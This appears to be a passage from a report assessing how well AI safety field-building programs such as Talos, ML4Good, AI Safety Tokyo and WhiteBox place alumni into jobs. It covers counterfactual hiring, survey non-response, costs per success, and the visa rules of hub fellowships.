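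The Hungarian groups say that most of their impact has come from helping a few very talented people into full-time roles. They don't say how many people, or which of the roles were in AI safety rather than elsewhere in effective altruism. They do estimate that 45 of about 68 attendances at seven conferences would probably not have happened without the groups.

*The hasty start of Budapest AI Safety* offers a reason for the silence about careers. It mentions one member who got into MATS, another who joined AI Safety Camp and a couple who significantly changed their career paths. The founder kept private notes on how much the group had helped them, but did not want to publish these even without names, because they were sensitive and full of guesswork. In a group this small, other members could easily work out who an anonymous success was. Groups could avoid this problem by pooling their results,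 so that nobody could identify individual Budapest members in the total. Pooling would also help to catch double counting, since MATS and AI Safety Camp may be counting the same two people as their own alumni.

AI Safety Tokyo has been more open. It began as a weekly discussion group that chose its own topics, and it mostly attracts professionals and academics. In its first year it held 47 meetings with an average of seven people, and 31 of its 52 attendees came more than once. Its founder, Blaine William Rogers, described four people he believed had changed direction. One was working closely with ALIGN, a new Japanese funder, and another had facilitated a BlueDot course and was starting an organization. The third was looking for engineering jobs on safety teams, and the fourth was still exploring a move into research. A strict placement count would include at most two of the four, or 4%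 of all attendees.

Rogers listed these results when he offered to sell an impact certificate, which lets a donor pay for good work after it is done. He did not claim full credit for the growth of AI safety in Japan, because large language models had made the subject a global priority that year and other groups had held their own events. A potential buyer asked how much of the group's success was due to Rogers, since everyone who had contributed could try to sell a certificate for the same results. Rogers first replied that the funder should work this out, then said that all the results he had listed could fairly be attributed to his work, except those he had explicitly excluded.

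In a later update, Rogers reported 54 new attendees but did not say what had happened to the four. He wrote that many regular members wanted careers in AI safety but lacked good opportunities to pursue them in Japan.

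## Talos in Brussels: a 70% placement rate and the question of who else would have been hired

The Talos Fellowship prepares people for careers in European AI policy. In a late-2025 appeal to donors, Talos Network, the organization behind it, wrote that 58 of 83 alumni, or 70%, had moved into roles contributing directly to advanced AI policy and safety. The appeal ended with a list of uncertainties, but the list left out one commenter's biggest question, which was whether the fellows do more to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe than the people employers would otherwise have hired. That question is hard to avoid in policy work, because a ministry or think tank with a vacancy usually fills it.

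### From a study group to a desk in Brussels

Training for Good, an organization with roots in effective altruism, launched the program in 2022 as the EU Tech Policy Fellowship. Fellows spent six weeks in an online study group and a week in Brussels. They then either did a placement of about three months or received a month's stipend and some coaching while they applied for policy jobs. Training for Good later split in two, and one half became Talos Network.

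The course now takes eight weeks. Fellows read about AI risks, regulation and European institutions, write a policy brief, and then meet policy professionals during a week in Brussels. The training track ends there, while fellows on the placement track go on to spend four to six months at a think tank or similar organization. Talos pays for the placements, according to *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows*, in which the think tank Centre for Future Generations introduces three fellows it had taken on at once.

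Most employers in EU policy are in Brussels, though the city is not one of the field's hubs. Talos also prefers EU citizens, since many of the most important jobs in EU institutions are closed to everyone else. It is therefore more likely than most programs outside the hubs to train people for jobs nearby.

Talos asks donors for €20,000 per six-month placement, but its total cost per fellow is higher. Its projected budget for 2026 was €2.5 million, and it trains about 50 fellows a year, or €50,000 per fellow. At a 70% success rate, that is about €71,000 for each alumnus in a relevant role. The true figure is somewhat lower because the budget also covers a new program for senior professionals. BlueDot's 2022 course cost about £440 per student, so Talos needs a far larger effect on each person to be as cost-effective.

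### Who are the 83?

Talos also claims an alumni network of "over 100 professionals", but the appeal doesn't explain why the success rate covers only 83 people. *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*, an earlier funding request by Conrad, gave the number of graduates as 66, and *My Experience as a Talos Fellow* (Mason-Williams, 2025) put the spring 2025 cohort at 20. That makes 86, close to 83, and another cohort of similar size later that year would bring the total to a little over 100. Talos probably left the newest cohort out of the calculation, which would be fair, since those fellows had only just finished the course or were still on placements.

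The 83 also seem to include people who never had a placement. Conrad's figure of 66 covered all the graduates so far, and he mentions 17 existing think tank placements alongside plans for 35 to 40 new fellows. If he meant 17 a year, fewer than half the fellows would get a think tank placement.

The appeal gives no separate success rate for each track. It claims that placements "significantly increase the chances" of getting a high-impact job, but comparing the two tracks could not establish this. According to Talos Network's call for the spring 2026 cohort, hosts may interview candidates, and placement-track fellows who don't secure a placement move to the training track. Because the placement track keeps only the fellows whom hosts accepted, its alumni would probably do better even if the placements taught them nothing.

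It is also unclear whether a placement can count as a success. From the outside, a fellow at a think tank looks much like any other junior analyst. But if the placements Talos pays for counted, it could raise its success rate by funding more of them, as BlueDot could with its career grants. The appeal's phrase "transitioned to roles" suggests jobs after the fellowship, though Talos doesn't define it. If 12 of the 58 were still on placements, only 46 of the 83 alumni, or 55%, would have found a job that somebody else was paying for.

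In a later recruitment post, Talos Network counts 130 alumni and claims that "over 70%" of its fellows have moved into relevant roles. If the percentage covers all 130, at least 92 people must qualify, 34 more than before. The 47 additional alumni probably come mostly from the autumn 2025 and spring 2026 cohorts, and placements for the spring cohort were due to run until October 2026. Some of the 34 would then be people whom Talos was paying or had only just stopped paying. Otherwise, the 70% refers to a smaller group, as it did in 2025.

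Outsiders can't easily tell whether a placement led to a job. The Centre for Future Generations lists a team member who "joined CFG as a Talos Fellow" and builds AI scenarios for its foresight unit. He may have been hired after his placement, or he may still have been on it when the page went up.

Talos describes the successful roles in several ways. In its appeal, it describes alumni as contributing to "advanced AI policy and safety" in one place and to "AI safety" in another. In its recruitment post, it writes that they "directly shape AI safety policy". An alumnus working on AI and competition law, perhaps at the Open Markets Institute, which hosts fellows, might fit only the first description.

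Mason-Williams is an example of how hard it can be to classify even one person. He did the fellowship alongside a PhD and was already connected to a doctoral center for safe and trusted AI. Afterward he wrote a paper arguing that AI policy needs more reproducible research, and presented it at a workshop on AI governance. He credits the fellowship with inspiring the paper. It is unclear whether he is one of the 58. BlueDot subtracted the people who worked on AI safety before its course, but Talos doesn't report how many of its fellows already did.

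Mason-Williams now organizes events for Talos alumni in London, so at least a few of them must live there. Talos lists two London organizations, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, among its alumni's employers. It doesn't publish alumni numbers by city, but some of the 58 may have moved to a hub. Other programs could claim credit for some of the 58, since nearly a third of Talos fellows also did another fellowship, according to Christopher Clay, who compiled alumni profiles from nine programs.

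Talos may well know what most of its alumni are doing, because there are few of them and it keeps in touch. A table of each person's track, previous work, current employer and city would answer most of these questions, but not the commenter's.

### What happens to the job without the fellow?

If a think tank with no money for another analyst takes on a Talos fellow for six months, the placement creates a job, and the fellow does work that nobody would otherwise have done. This takes €20,000 and a supervisor's time. Talos makes this argument most strongly for government bodies, some of which can't accept staff funded entirely by one American donor. It wants money from other donors for placements there "that otherwise cannot exist".

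If the think tank would have paid for a trainee anyway, the subsidy frees €20,000 of its own money, which it might spend on a second trainee or a conference. The field could still benefit, but the donor has in effect made a grant to the think tank, and could have done that without a fellowship.

The subsidy can also lead to a better hire. A think tank that could otherwise afford only a generalist may get someone with a machine learning degree who has spent eight weeks studying AI regulation. The gain is the difference between what the two would have achieved. If they are equally good, the placement changes who gets the job, which matters a great deal to both of them but doesn't improve AI policy.

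The same reasoning applies to permanent jobs, except that the employer is now paying and would probably have filled the vacancy anyway. According to Conrad, many placements turn into full-time jobs for people who "otherwise may not have entered the field". Even if this is true of all of them, the people who would have been hired instead might also have needed those jobs to enter the field.

The size of the gain depends on how good the person hired instead would have been. In the table, a year of the fellow's work is worth 100 points, and the other numbers are invented.

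| Without the fellow | Gain from the fellow's year |
|---|---|
| The job does not exist | 100 |
| Even odds that it stays empty or goes to someone worth 80 | 60 |
| It goes to someone worth 80 | 20 |
| It goes to someone worth 100 | 0 |

If the average gain were 20 points, a year of work by all 58 successful alumni would add about 12 person-years to the field. At 60 points, it would add about 35. Both figures assume that none of the 58 would have found these jobs without Talos. If half would have found them anyway, the program's contribution would fall to about 6 or 17 person-years.

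The table leaves out what the runner-up does next. If she takes a safety job that would otherwise have stayed empty, the field still gains a worker. If she beats a third candidate to a job, the same question applies to him, and so on until someone either leaves the field or fills a job that would have stayed empty. An extra fellow therefore adds much more when employers struggle to fill jobs than when good candidates outnumber the openings.

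People will also disagree about what makes one candidate better than another. The commenter cared about reducing the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the runner-up for a job at the EU AI Office is an excellent lawyer who thinks such risks are exaggerated. A donor who shares the commenter's concern may see a large gain in hiring the fellow instead, while someone who agrees with the lawyer will see no gain, or even a loss. Better career data can't settle that disagreement, but a program could at least say which kind of improvement it claims.

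### Are good candidates scarce?

Talos cites a survey of employers as independent validation of its success, claiming in the appeal that it ranked as the "#2 source of AI policy talent globally". The result in 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) is more modest. Thirty-eight people at leading organizations in the field answered questions about whom they wanted to hire and how candidates could prepare. They repeatedly mentioned several programs as good ways to build skills, with BlueDot's courses listed first and Talos second, followed by MATS and by fellowships at the Centre for the Governance of AI, ERA and Pivotal Research.

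The list covers AI safety jobs in general, so it isn't a ranking of sources of policy talent. It also omits the number of mentions for each program, and with 38 respondents the order could depend on one or two people. Still, second place is impressive for a program of Talos's size. MATS, which came third, already had more alumni in 2023 than Talos had in 2025.

An employer who recommends Talos has probably met some fellows and thought well of them. The recommendation is useful evidence that the fellows are capable, but it doesn't rule out a selection effect or show how the fellows compare with the other people the employer could have hired.

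Some respondents may also have received fellows for free. Talos reports that many hosts have taken fellows in every cohort since 2022 and regard the fellowship as their best channel for recruiting full-time staff. These hosts evidently think a fellow is worth the time spent on supervision, but Talos would have to ask them to pay €20,000 to find out whether they think a fellow is worth that much. One listed host, the Future of Life Institute, has put up money. *Talos Network* (2026), published by the institute, records a recommended grant of $129,000 for the fellowship, enough for about seven placements at the $18,000 Conrad quoted. But the institute also funds AI safety work, so it may have made the grant more to support the field than to meet its own need for staff.

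The survey's findings on scarcity are better evidence for Talos than the ranking is. Employers had trouble finding people with policy experience and "European citizens with AI context", and the second group is almost exactly what Talos tries to produce. A Brussels employer who loses the only such candidate on a shortlist may have to leave the job unfilled for months or hire someone who must learn about AI from scratch.

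However, the AI context may not be hard to learn. Several respondents thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could be enough for talented people, or people with one to three years of relevant experience, to get jobs outside technical research. A runner-up who already knows EU policy could take BlueDot's free course and be nearly as useful a few months later.

Other surveys suggest that the shortage is mostly of experienced people. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that hiring managers in research, policy and communications said they had the most difficulty finding people who can lead work independently. MATS found in its interviews that employers had become extremely selective, although it spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical work. Policy organizations publish very little about their hiring needs, so this evidence may not describe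 Brussels well.

Beginners seem much easier to find. Talos Network reported 1,000 applications for spring 2025, up from 32 in 2022, and Mason-Williams recalls "thousands". Many were presumably unsuitable, but if only one in 20 of the 980 applicants who didn't get in was nearly as good as the fellows, there were 49 plausible replacements for a cohort of 20. Roughly 15 to 20 fellowships now prepare people for AI governance, and together they probably produce several hundred graduates a year. However, a few of those fellowships have admitted fewer people than they had room for, so a long list of applicants may contain few good ones.

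Employers also find people whom the field's recruiters have never heard of. 80,000 Hours said in a 2026 job advertisement that about half the people hired in its searches had never been in its candidate database. This is a reason to doubt that a job would have stayed empty just because nobody in the AI safety community could name someone else for it, though it doesn't show how good the next candidate was.

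The recruitment post contains some evidence that jobs are scarce too. Talos wants to set up an incubator because Europe has too few organizations working on AI governance. If so, there can't be many jobs for its alumni, and one effect of training more people will be more competition for those jobs. Alumni who start organizations relieve this shortage. Talos names three organizations that its alumni co-founded, including CeSIA, although Talos shouldn't get credit for all of CeSIA's work.

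Employers probably lack experienced people but not promising beginners. This favors placements that create a post over help in competing for an existing one. A beginner in an extra post can gain the experience employers need in a few years, whereas a beginner who wins an existing post mostly takes that opportunity from someone else. The shortage of experienced people also favors Talos's new program for people with at least ten years of experience, whose placements last 12 months and cost €50,000. When Talos proposed them, it acknowledged that senior fellows might have less impact than expected. It has since called the first pilot "strong" without publishing results.

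### Screening as a service

Employers often can't tell which candidates are good, contrary to the assumption made so far. Talos may be valuable mainly because it finds out for them.

Applicants for spring 2026 first filled in a form with short essays. Those shortlisted took a 90-minute test and a half-hour automated interview, and the best of them then had a live interview with Talos staff. Hosts meet only applicants who pass every stage. If each form takes ten minutes to read, 1,000 forms take 167 hours, or about a month of one person's work. If ten think tanks each had to read the same 1,000 forms, they would spend about ten months of staff time in total, instead of the one month it would take Talos to read them for everyone.

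Applicants benefit as well. *New talent is coming to AI safety* points out that people might collectively spend thousands of hours applying for a single post. It suggests joint recruitment and rosters of candidates who have already passed an assessment, and Talos already works somewhat like both.

The placement continues the screening. Even a good interview predicts performance only moderately well, but after six months of reports and meetings, an employer can tell whether someone can do the job. The employer can then offer a contract with much less risk of a bad hire, or quietly choose not to offer one.

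This is a better answer to the commenter than the claim that good people are rare. A busy think tank may pick someone mediocre even if 70 of the 1,000 applicants are excellent. A program that reliably sends it one of those 70 improves the hire, whether or not the course taught them anything.

If screening is the main benefit, though, the rest of the program is harder to justify. A test and a shared list of good candidates would cost far less than eight weeks of teaching and a trip to Brussels. A high placement rate would also mostly be a sign that Talos chooses well. And when many employers rely on one selector, each mistake has a larger effect. An applicant whom Talos wrongly rejects loses the chance to impress a dozen hosts, but a dozen separate recruiters would probably not all have made the same mistake.

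To learn who else would have been hired, Talos could ask each host before a placement whether it has money for the post and whom it would take if no fellow were available. It could also follow up with hosts that wanted a fellow and didn't get one. If those hosts left the post unfilled, the placements probably create jobs. If they soon hired someone else, Talos could ask how that person is doing.

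## ML4Good: follow-up of short bootcamps run in many countries

ML4Good runs free residential bootcamps, now eight days long, for people who want to work in AI safety. In 2026 it published an impact assessment based on a survey of its alumni. ML4Good's program director says the assessment gives the survey's response rate, extrapolates to alumni who didn't answer, and reports the full cost of each success. We have not seen the assessment, so this account relies on the director's description and uses invented figures to test the method.

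### Twenty places per bootcamp

ML4Good began in France in 2022 as a project of EffiSciences, whose AI unit later became CeSIA. ML4Good wrote in a job advertisement that EffiSciences had tried many ways of bringing people into AI safety and found the bootcamp the most effective. Carolina Oliveira told Gaspar that the alternatives included hackathons, talks and online courses. The comparison was probably biased toward the bootcamp, because someone who gives up a week or more for AI safety is likely to be more committed than someone who comes to an evening talk, and so more likely to enter the field even if the two events had the same effect.

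ML4Good lists later bootcamps in Switzerland, Germany, the UK, Brazil and Colombia, and another took place in Singapore in September 2025. Some of the earlier ones were longer. *My experience at ML4Good AI safety bootcamp* describes a ten-day bootcamp in the UK in March 2024, with a schedule from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. For autumn 2026, ML4Good (2026) advertised one bootcamp in the UK and three in France, split between a technical track and a track on governance and strategy. Participants pay for travel but not for teaching, food or accommodation.

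Oliveira spoke of 12 bootcamps in one year. With about 20 people at each, that makes about 240 participants, close to the 250 a year that CeSIA reports.

A typical bootcamp received 130 to 150 applications, she said. ML4Good interviewed about 40 people for 15 minutes each and accepted 20, about one applicant in seven. It added the interviews because applicants had begun to write their forms with language models and could fake motivation that way. It also began to recruit more people with work experience, partly because they are easier to place than students. If ML4Good's placement rate rises after that change, the teaching may not be the reason.

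### What the assessment covers

The program director announced the assessment in a comment under Thomas-Walters's audit of 17 other programs, and said the audit had prompted ML4Good to publish it. ML4Good had previously used the assessment in a funding application, so readers have the same reason to be cautious as with a donation appeal. Unlike most appeals, though, it reports a response rate and lists caveats.

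The director also said that ML4Good had chosen its outcome measures before it surveyed its alumni, but not before the bootcamps took place. This prevents a program from reading the answers and then picking the most flattering definition of success, but staff can still use what they already know about alumni. ML4Good has a Slack workspace for participants and meets alumni at conferences, so staff could have noticed that many alumni were on fellowships and decided to count fellowships as a success. I have no reason to think they did, but defining success before a bootcamp began would rule this out.

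A single definition will also become harder to apply as ML4Good adds programs. It is testing one for lawyers, many of whom may want to understand AI risk to do their current jobs better. A lawyer who stays at the same firm would be a failure in most placement counts. In a form for prospective teachers, ML4Good mentions a bootcamp for founders and asks about experience in founding organizations, biosecurity and AI safety. Results from the earlier bootcamps may be of little use in predicting how the new programs will turn out.

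ML4Good also has regional aims, which a placement count doesn't measure. Its *Autumn '26 Re-application* (2026) asks people to choose a bootcamp in their part of the world, to reduce travel and build regional connections. ML4Good's list of alumni destinations includes the European Commission and two French organizations, CeSIA and SaferAI, so some alumni may well work near where they trained, but the list doesn't include numbers.

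Oliveira put the average budget at €30,000 per bootcamp, or €1,500 per participant. The cheapest she mentioned cost €22,000 for 20 people, and one with 26 people cost about €40,000. These costs per participant are slightly higher than Arb Research's estimate implies for AI Safety Camp, but ML4Good also has to house and feed everyone.

The full cost should include the staff who work between bootcamps. ML4Good had two full-time staff when Oliveira gave the interview. If together they cost €120,000 a year, and the €30,000 doesn't include them, they would add €10,000 to each of 12 bootcamps and bring the cost per participant to €2,000. With the same alumni outcomes, the cost of each success would rise by a third.

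### Alumni who don't answer

Suppose ML4Good surveys 200 alumni of ten bootcamps, which cost €300,000 in total. Eighty people answer, and 24 of them, or 30%, work in AI safety. The simplest extrapolation is to assume that 30% of the other 120 do too. The table shows how the results change if fewer of them do.

| Share of the 120 non-respondents in AI safety | Total in AI safety | Share of all 200 alumni | Cost per person in AI safety |
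|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, the same as respondents | 60 | 30% | €5,000 |
| 15%, half as many | 42 | 21% | €7,100 |
| 7.5%, a quarter as many | 33 | 16.5% | €9,100 |
| None | 24 | 12% | €12,500 |

The response rate limits how far the true cost can exceed the estimate in the first row. With 40% of alumni answering, the true cost can be at most 2.5 times the estimate, because the 24 people who reported safety jobs still count even if none of the others has one. If 80% had answered, the limit would be 1.25 times. For AI Safety Camp, where just under 10% answered, it was more than ten times. Readers of ML4Good's assessment should therefore check the response rate before the headline result.

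The first row is right only if people with safety jobs are no more likely to answer than people without them, which seems doubtful. According to Oliveira, there was little follow-up after a bootcamp beyond occasional meetups at conferences and some updates, which probably keep ML4Good in touch mainly with people still interested in the field. *Where do MATS alumni go?* describes a 2025 survey of 123 MATS alumni as heavily skewed toward engaged and successful people. MATS lasts months, so if its survey has this problem, a survey of people who attended a one-week bootcamp probably has it too.

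There are also reasons to expect non-respondents to have done better than respondents. Most respondents to the MATS survey came from recent cohorts. If the same is true at ML4Good, many respondents will have had little time to find a job, while people who attended in 2022 have had years to find one but may have missed the survey because they no longer use their university email addresses. Alumni who became civil servants may also prefer not to answer questions about their work. I still expect non-respondents to have done worse on the whole, and the second row looks more plausible to me than the first.

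The director did not explain in the comment how ML4Good extrapolated. It could have improved on the first row by extrapolating separately for different kinds of alumni. Suppose the 200 alumni are half students and half professionals, and that 50 professionals and 30 students answered the survey. If 20 of those professionals and 4 of those students have safety jobs, applying 40% to all the professionals and 13% to all the students gives 53 people instead of 60. This corrects for professionals answering more often, but still assumes that the professionals who didn't answer did as well as those who did.

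ML4Good could also compare alumni who answered the first email with those who needed reminders. Suppose 50 people answered the first email and 18 of them (36%) had safety jobs, while 30 answered only after several reminders and 6 of them (20%) had safety jobs. The 120 people who never answered are probably more like the second group. If 20% of them have safety jobs, the total is 48, or 24% of all 200 alumni.

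The best check would be to pick 30 of the 120 non-respondents at random and find out what they do, by phone if necessary. If 5 of the 30 work in AI safety, the estimate is 20 among the non-respondents and 44 overall, or 22%. With such a small sample, the 95% confidence interval for the overall share would run from about 16% to 32%. But ML4Good would no longer have to guess how respondents differ from non-respondents, and someone could look up 30 people in a day or two.

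### Eight days and a job a year later

An ML4Good bootcamp provides very little training for a new profession. It runs from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. for eight days, or 96 hours including meals, and participants agree to spend another 10 to 20 hours preparing. The total is less than three weeks of full-time work. *Reflections on ML4Good*, by a participant in Germany in 2024, calls the content introductory, though ambitious. *Experience Report ML4Good AI Governance Bootcamp Lyon May*, by a mid-career project manager who planned to apply to Talos next, describes seven days as too short for research.

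A bootcamp might matter more for what people decide there than for what they learn. One person who attended in France in 2025 wrote, in a comment on *My experience at ML4Good AI safety bootcamp*, that they left with a specific step-by-step plan for contributing to the field, which they had lacked before, and many new contacts. If someone goes home with such a plan and applies for five jobs the next month, that one week could greatly affect where they work a year later. But this person decided to attend only after reading the post, so the post may also have contributed to any change in their career.

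Over a year, other courses and contacts can also affect alumni's careers. ML4Good prefers applicants who have already started learning about AI safety, for example through a BlueDot course, a local group's events or extensive reading. Many of them would have continued in the field without a bootcamp.

BlueDot gave its 2022 course credit only for people who had not already wanted an AI safety career. Under that rule, ML4Good would get credit for almost nobody, which seems too harsh. Many people intend to change careers and never do, so a bootcamp that gets more of them to follow through deserves some credit.

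The effect could still be much smaller than the placement rate. Suppose each of 20 participants has a 40% chance of entering the field without the bootcamp and a 50% chance with it. On average, 10 will enter the field, 2 more than without the bootcamp. ML4Good would have spent €3,000 per person who entered, but €15,000 per person added. If the bootcamp raised the chance to only 42%, it would add 0.4 people on average, at €75,000 per person added. In a cohort of 20, luck could easily hide the difference between these two cases.

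Better questions would help a little. After a month, ML4Good could ask alumni which jobs and programs they had applied to and whom they had contacted. After a year, it could ask how they had heard about their current job. The link between the bootcamp and the job is fairly strong if a bootcamp teacher told them about it, and weak if they found it through a recruiter after two more fellowships. These answers wouldn't show what would have happened without the bootcamp, but people can usually remember who told them about a job.

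### A place at MATS is not yet a job

ML4Good lists MATS, the UK AI Safety Institute and the Future of Life Institute among the "leading AIS organisations" where alumni have gone on to roles. MATS mostly takes people as fellows, who are still in training, though some alumni may have joined its staff.

Fellows have to find work when their fellowship ends after a few months, and only about half of the alumni who answered MATS's 2024 survey had a job or internship in alignment. Competition for places at MATS is strong, so getting one is a good sign, but it doesn't guarantee employment.

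Counting fellowships as placements can change a placement rate a lot. If 6 of 20 bootcamp alumni have safety jobs and 4 are on fellowships, the rate is 30% without the fellowships and 50% with them. If 2 of the 4 fellows later find safety jobs and nobody else's situation changes, the rate should eventually be 40%. A survey soon after the bootcamp will find more people on fellowships than a later one, so whether fellowships count matters most for the newest alumni.

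A fellowship place is also more likely than a job to go to someone else if the alumnus doesn't take it, because an employer who can't find a suitable person may leave a post empty. MATS has about 120 fellows per cohort, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, and many more applicants than places. If the ML4Good alumnus had never applied, another applicant would almost certainly have taken the place. ML4Good may have sent MATS a better fellow, but it probably didn't increase the number of fellows.

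When alumni go on to further training, ML4Good's cost per success also understates the total spent on their careers. If the project manager from Lyon gets into Talos and then finds a policy job, the bootcamp will have cost about €1,500 and the fellowship about €50,000. ML4Good could correctly report only its own spending, but the two programs together would have spent about 34 times as much. Organizations that helped earlier may also claim some of the credit. CEEALAR, a British residence for people working on effective altruism projects, considers ML4Good its most counterfactual success because the organizers of the UK bootcamp met there.

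ML4Good has not been consistent about whether it wants participants to do more training after its bootcamps. Oliveira said its board wanted people to be ready to contribute right away, rather than go through several fellowships first. The 2026 advertisement invites people who want to speed up their next step toward "a fellowship, a job, or an ambitious AI Safety project". An alumnus who goes to MATS is a success by the advertisement's standard but not yet by the board's. Reporting fellowships and jobs separately would let readers apply either standard.

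### Rejected applicants and people who couldn't come

The program director acknowledged that ML4Good had not published a comparison group or followed up rejected applicants, and wrote that it would aim to do so for its next cohort. There is no public sign yet that this work has begun. If the next cohort means the autumn 2026 bootcamps, a follow-up a year later could not produce results before the end of 2027, because the last of the four European bootcamps is due to end on October 27.

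ML4Good should have enough rejected applicants to form a comparison group. If it interviews 40 applicants for each bootcamp and accepts 20, it rejects about 240 interviewees a year across 12 bootcamps. All of them wanted to attend and applied well enough to get an interview. But the interview tests mainly for motivation, which probably also helps people find safety jobs, so the accepted group would probably do better even without the bootcamp. One person who has rated ML4Good applicants also objects that a comparison near the cutoff would miss the few strongest participants, for whom the program mainly exists.

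ML4Good could also compare participants with people it accepted who then couldn't attend, for whom it has a re-application form. They passed the same interview as the participants, so differences in motivation should be much smaller. There can't be many of them, though. One bootcamp planned for 30 people had 26, and if two of the 20 people accepted to each bootcamp drop out, there would be only 24 a year across 12 bootcamps.

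Their reasons for missing the bootcamp can also bias the results. Someone who canceled because a safety organization had just hired them would make the bootcamp look less useful than it is, while someone who canceled to care for a sick parent might make it look more useful. ML4Good could ask for the reason on the form, but people who already have a safety job are unlikely to re-apply, so it would need to contact everyone who missed a bootcamp, not just those who still want to attend one.

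## Programs in Asia and the move of alumni to hub jobs

Programs in Asia publish much more about whom they admit than about what their alumni do later. WhiteBox Research in Manila is the best documented. It admitted 13 people in 2024 and hoped to get at least one of them into an outside fellowship such as MATS. It also wanted to build an AI safety community in Southeast Asia. These goals can conflict, because an alumnus who leaves for MATS and settles in Berkeley may contribute little to the community in Manila.

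### Thirteen fellows in Manila

WhiteBox started in August 2023 to teach mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Its fellowship was part-time and in person, with eight-hour sessions on Saturdays for five months. It accepted 13 of 53 applicants, with an average age of 21, and 10 of them went on to the research phase.

In a funding request from summer 2024, WhiteBox Research reported that five fellows (38% of the cohort) had been invited to the lab program of Apart Research, which runs research hackathons. All five had placed in those hackathons, so Apart already knew their work. On average, participants had gone from "neutral" about a career in safety research to ranking it among their top three career plans. These results date from before the fellowship ended, so they are promising but don't show what careers the participants went on to have.

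WhiteBox also published targets in advance and attached probabilities to them, which few programs do. It wanted at least one fellow to get a research fellowship, job or grant by the end of 2024 that took up at least half their working time and that they would not have got without WhiteBox. The team put the chance of this at 52%, then raised it to 75% after the invitations from Apart. If it met that target, it saw a 65% chance of placing at least two more fellows by May 2025. These estimates imply about a 49% chance of meeting both targets.

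WhiteBox had already relaxed the first of these targets. In an update that spring, Tan, one of the founders, described the target as a full-time fellowship such as MATS. By July a half-time position was enough, and Apart Lab and SPAR, which people can join remotely, also counted. WhiteBox explained that getting someone into MATS might be too difficult. The change also meant that WhiteBox could meet the target without anyone leaving Manila.

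The forecasts assumed full funding for a second cohort. WhiteBox had asked the Long-Term Future Fund for $136,240 and received $93,200, enough for the smaller of its two budgets, so the probabilities arguably no longer applied. Tan's final grant reports link to a retrospective on the first cohort. Even with complete career data, the target would be hard to check, because a single acceptance could determine whether it was met, and someone would have to judge whether that person would have been accepted anyway.

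### India, Singapore, Indonesia and Japan

Axiom Futures, an Indian organization that grew out of the fellowship provider Impact Academy, ran a pilot for aspiring alignment researchers in summer 2024. According to Axiom Futures, fellows worked full-time for two months with housing and an office in Bangalore, and the program paid for a week in London. Its description doesn't include the number of fellows or their later jobs. Axiom Futures also offered a course for beginners. *Launching applications for AI Safety Careers Course India* describes the course as lasting eight to ten weeks, but as an announcement it could not have included results.

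Impact Academy recruits worldwide. Its announcement, *Launching applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship*, advertised placements of three to six months at organizations including the UK AI Security Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, with a chance to stay on full-time. Impact Academy also offered $2,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate. The announcement has no figures on cohort size or careers.

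AI Safety Asia trains people who may already have the right job. Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *AISA Governance Academy* describes a 12-week pilot for junior researchers and government staff, starting in the Philippines and Indonesia. The entry doesn't include the number of participants or what they did afterward. As with ML4Good's program for lawyers, a placement count would miss people who stay in their jobs and do them better.

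ML4Good ran a bootcamp in Singapore, apparently its first in Asia, from September 20 to 28, 2025. A one-year follow-up would not have been due until September 2026, and there don't seem to be separate results for Singapore yet. Career results for the Singapore AI Safety Hub are also hard to find. In Japan, AI Safety Tokyo's founder didn't say where the four attendees who had changed direction ended up living.

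Missing figures are not evidence that these programs failed or succeeded. A group with two or three staff may not have time to write up its results, or may send them only to its funder.

The organizers of a Condor Camp held in South Africa in November 2024 posted a short but useful report on 24 participants on the funding site Manifund. A third had applied to entry-level positions such as the Anthropic and Impact Academy fellowships, and 8% had reached the later stages. A quarter were building up AI safety locally, and participants had founded groups at two universities. Another 8% had worked on evaluations for the UK AI Security Institute through a Cape Town organization. In a group this small, 8% is only two people, but the report distinguishes participants who were trying to join programs elsewhere from those who were building something at home.

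### Where the 2026 fellowships are

An alumnus of an introductory program in Manila or Bangalore will often need a research fellowship next, and the best-known ones are in hubs. Four of them had these rules for 2026:

| Fellowship | Where fellows work | Visas and remote work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May and July cohorts | Berkeley, London, or remotely within the US, UK or Canada | No visa sponsorship; fellows must already have the right to work or obtain it themselves |
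| Astra, from September | Berkeley, with a London site for people based in the UK | Supports J-1 visas; remote only in rare cases |
| MATS, summer | Mostly Berkeley, some in London | London is the fallback for people who can't get a US visa |
| OpenAI, from September | Workspace in Berkeley | Remote work allowed |

Anthropic has the strictest conditions. A fellow must be in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada throughout the four months, with permission to work there. The *Anthropic Fellows Program* listing on the job site Built In has the same rule. Someone in Manila with only a Philippine passport can't do the fellowship from home, and Anthropic won't sponsor a visa for it. Anthropic does sponsor visas for permanent staff, so it could in principle help the same person move for a job, but not for the fellowship that might lead to one.

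These rules matter because the fellowship is a common way into Anthropic. The company said that over 40% of earlier fellows received a full-time offer, while Business Today later reported 25% to 50%. Most people in Asia would first have to get the right to work in one of the three countries some other way, for example through a degree there. The rules may therefore lead ambitious alumni to emigrate earlier, before they have a safety job.

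Astra, a fellowship run by the Berkeley research center Constellation, is more accessible because it supports visas. But *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* restricts the London site to people already based in the UK. MATS and Impact Academy have both offered another hub as the backup for fellows with visa problems. *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow* lists London as the alternative for fellows who can't get a US visa, and Impact Academy promised fellows with visa delays a desk at an office in a hub. An earlier edition of MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* also encouraged people who stayed for the extension to work from London, Berkeley, Boston or Washington.

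Hubs also pay far more. Anthropic's weekly stipend in the US is $3,850, about 22 times the $178 that WhiteBox paid a fellow for finishing its whole five-month program. WhiteBox fellows worked only 10 to 15 hours a week and had much lower living costs, but few local programs could compete with that stipend.

Some next steps don't require a move to a hub. OpenAI (2026) lets fellows work remotely, although eligibility depends on conditions in its application form. *Young Ambassador, Technology and Society Program, Carnegie India* advertises a year of full-time policy work in New Delhi. A fellow there might work on AI, semiconductors or digital public infrastructure, and only some of this would count as AI safety. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes a research fellowship in Cape Town. Alumni would still have to leave Asia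 for it, but they would be moving to a city with far fewer safety employers than London.

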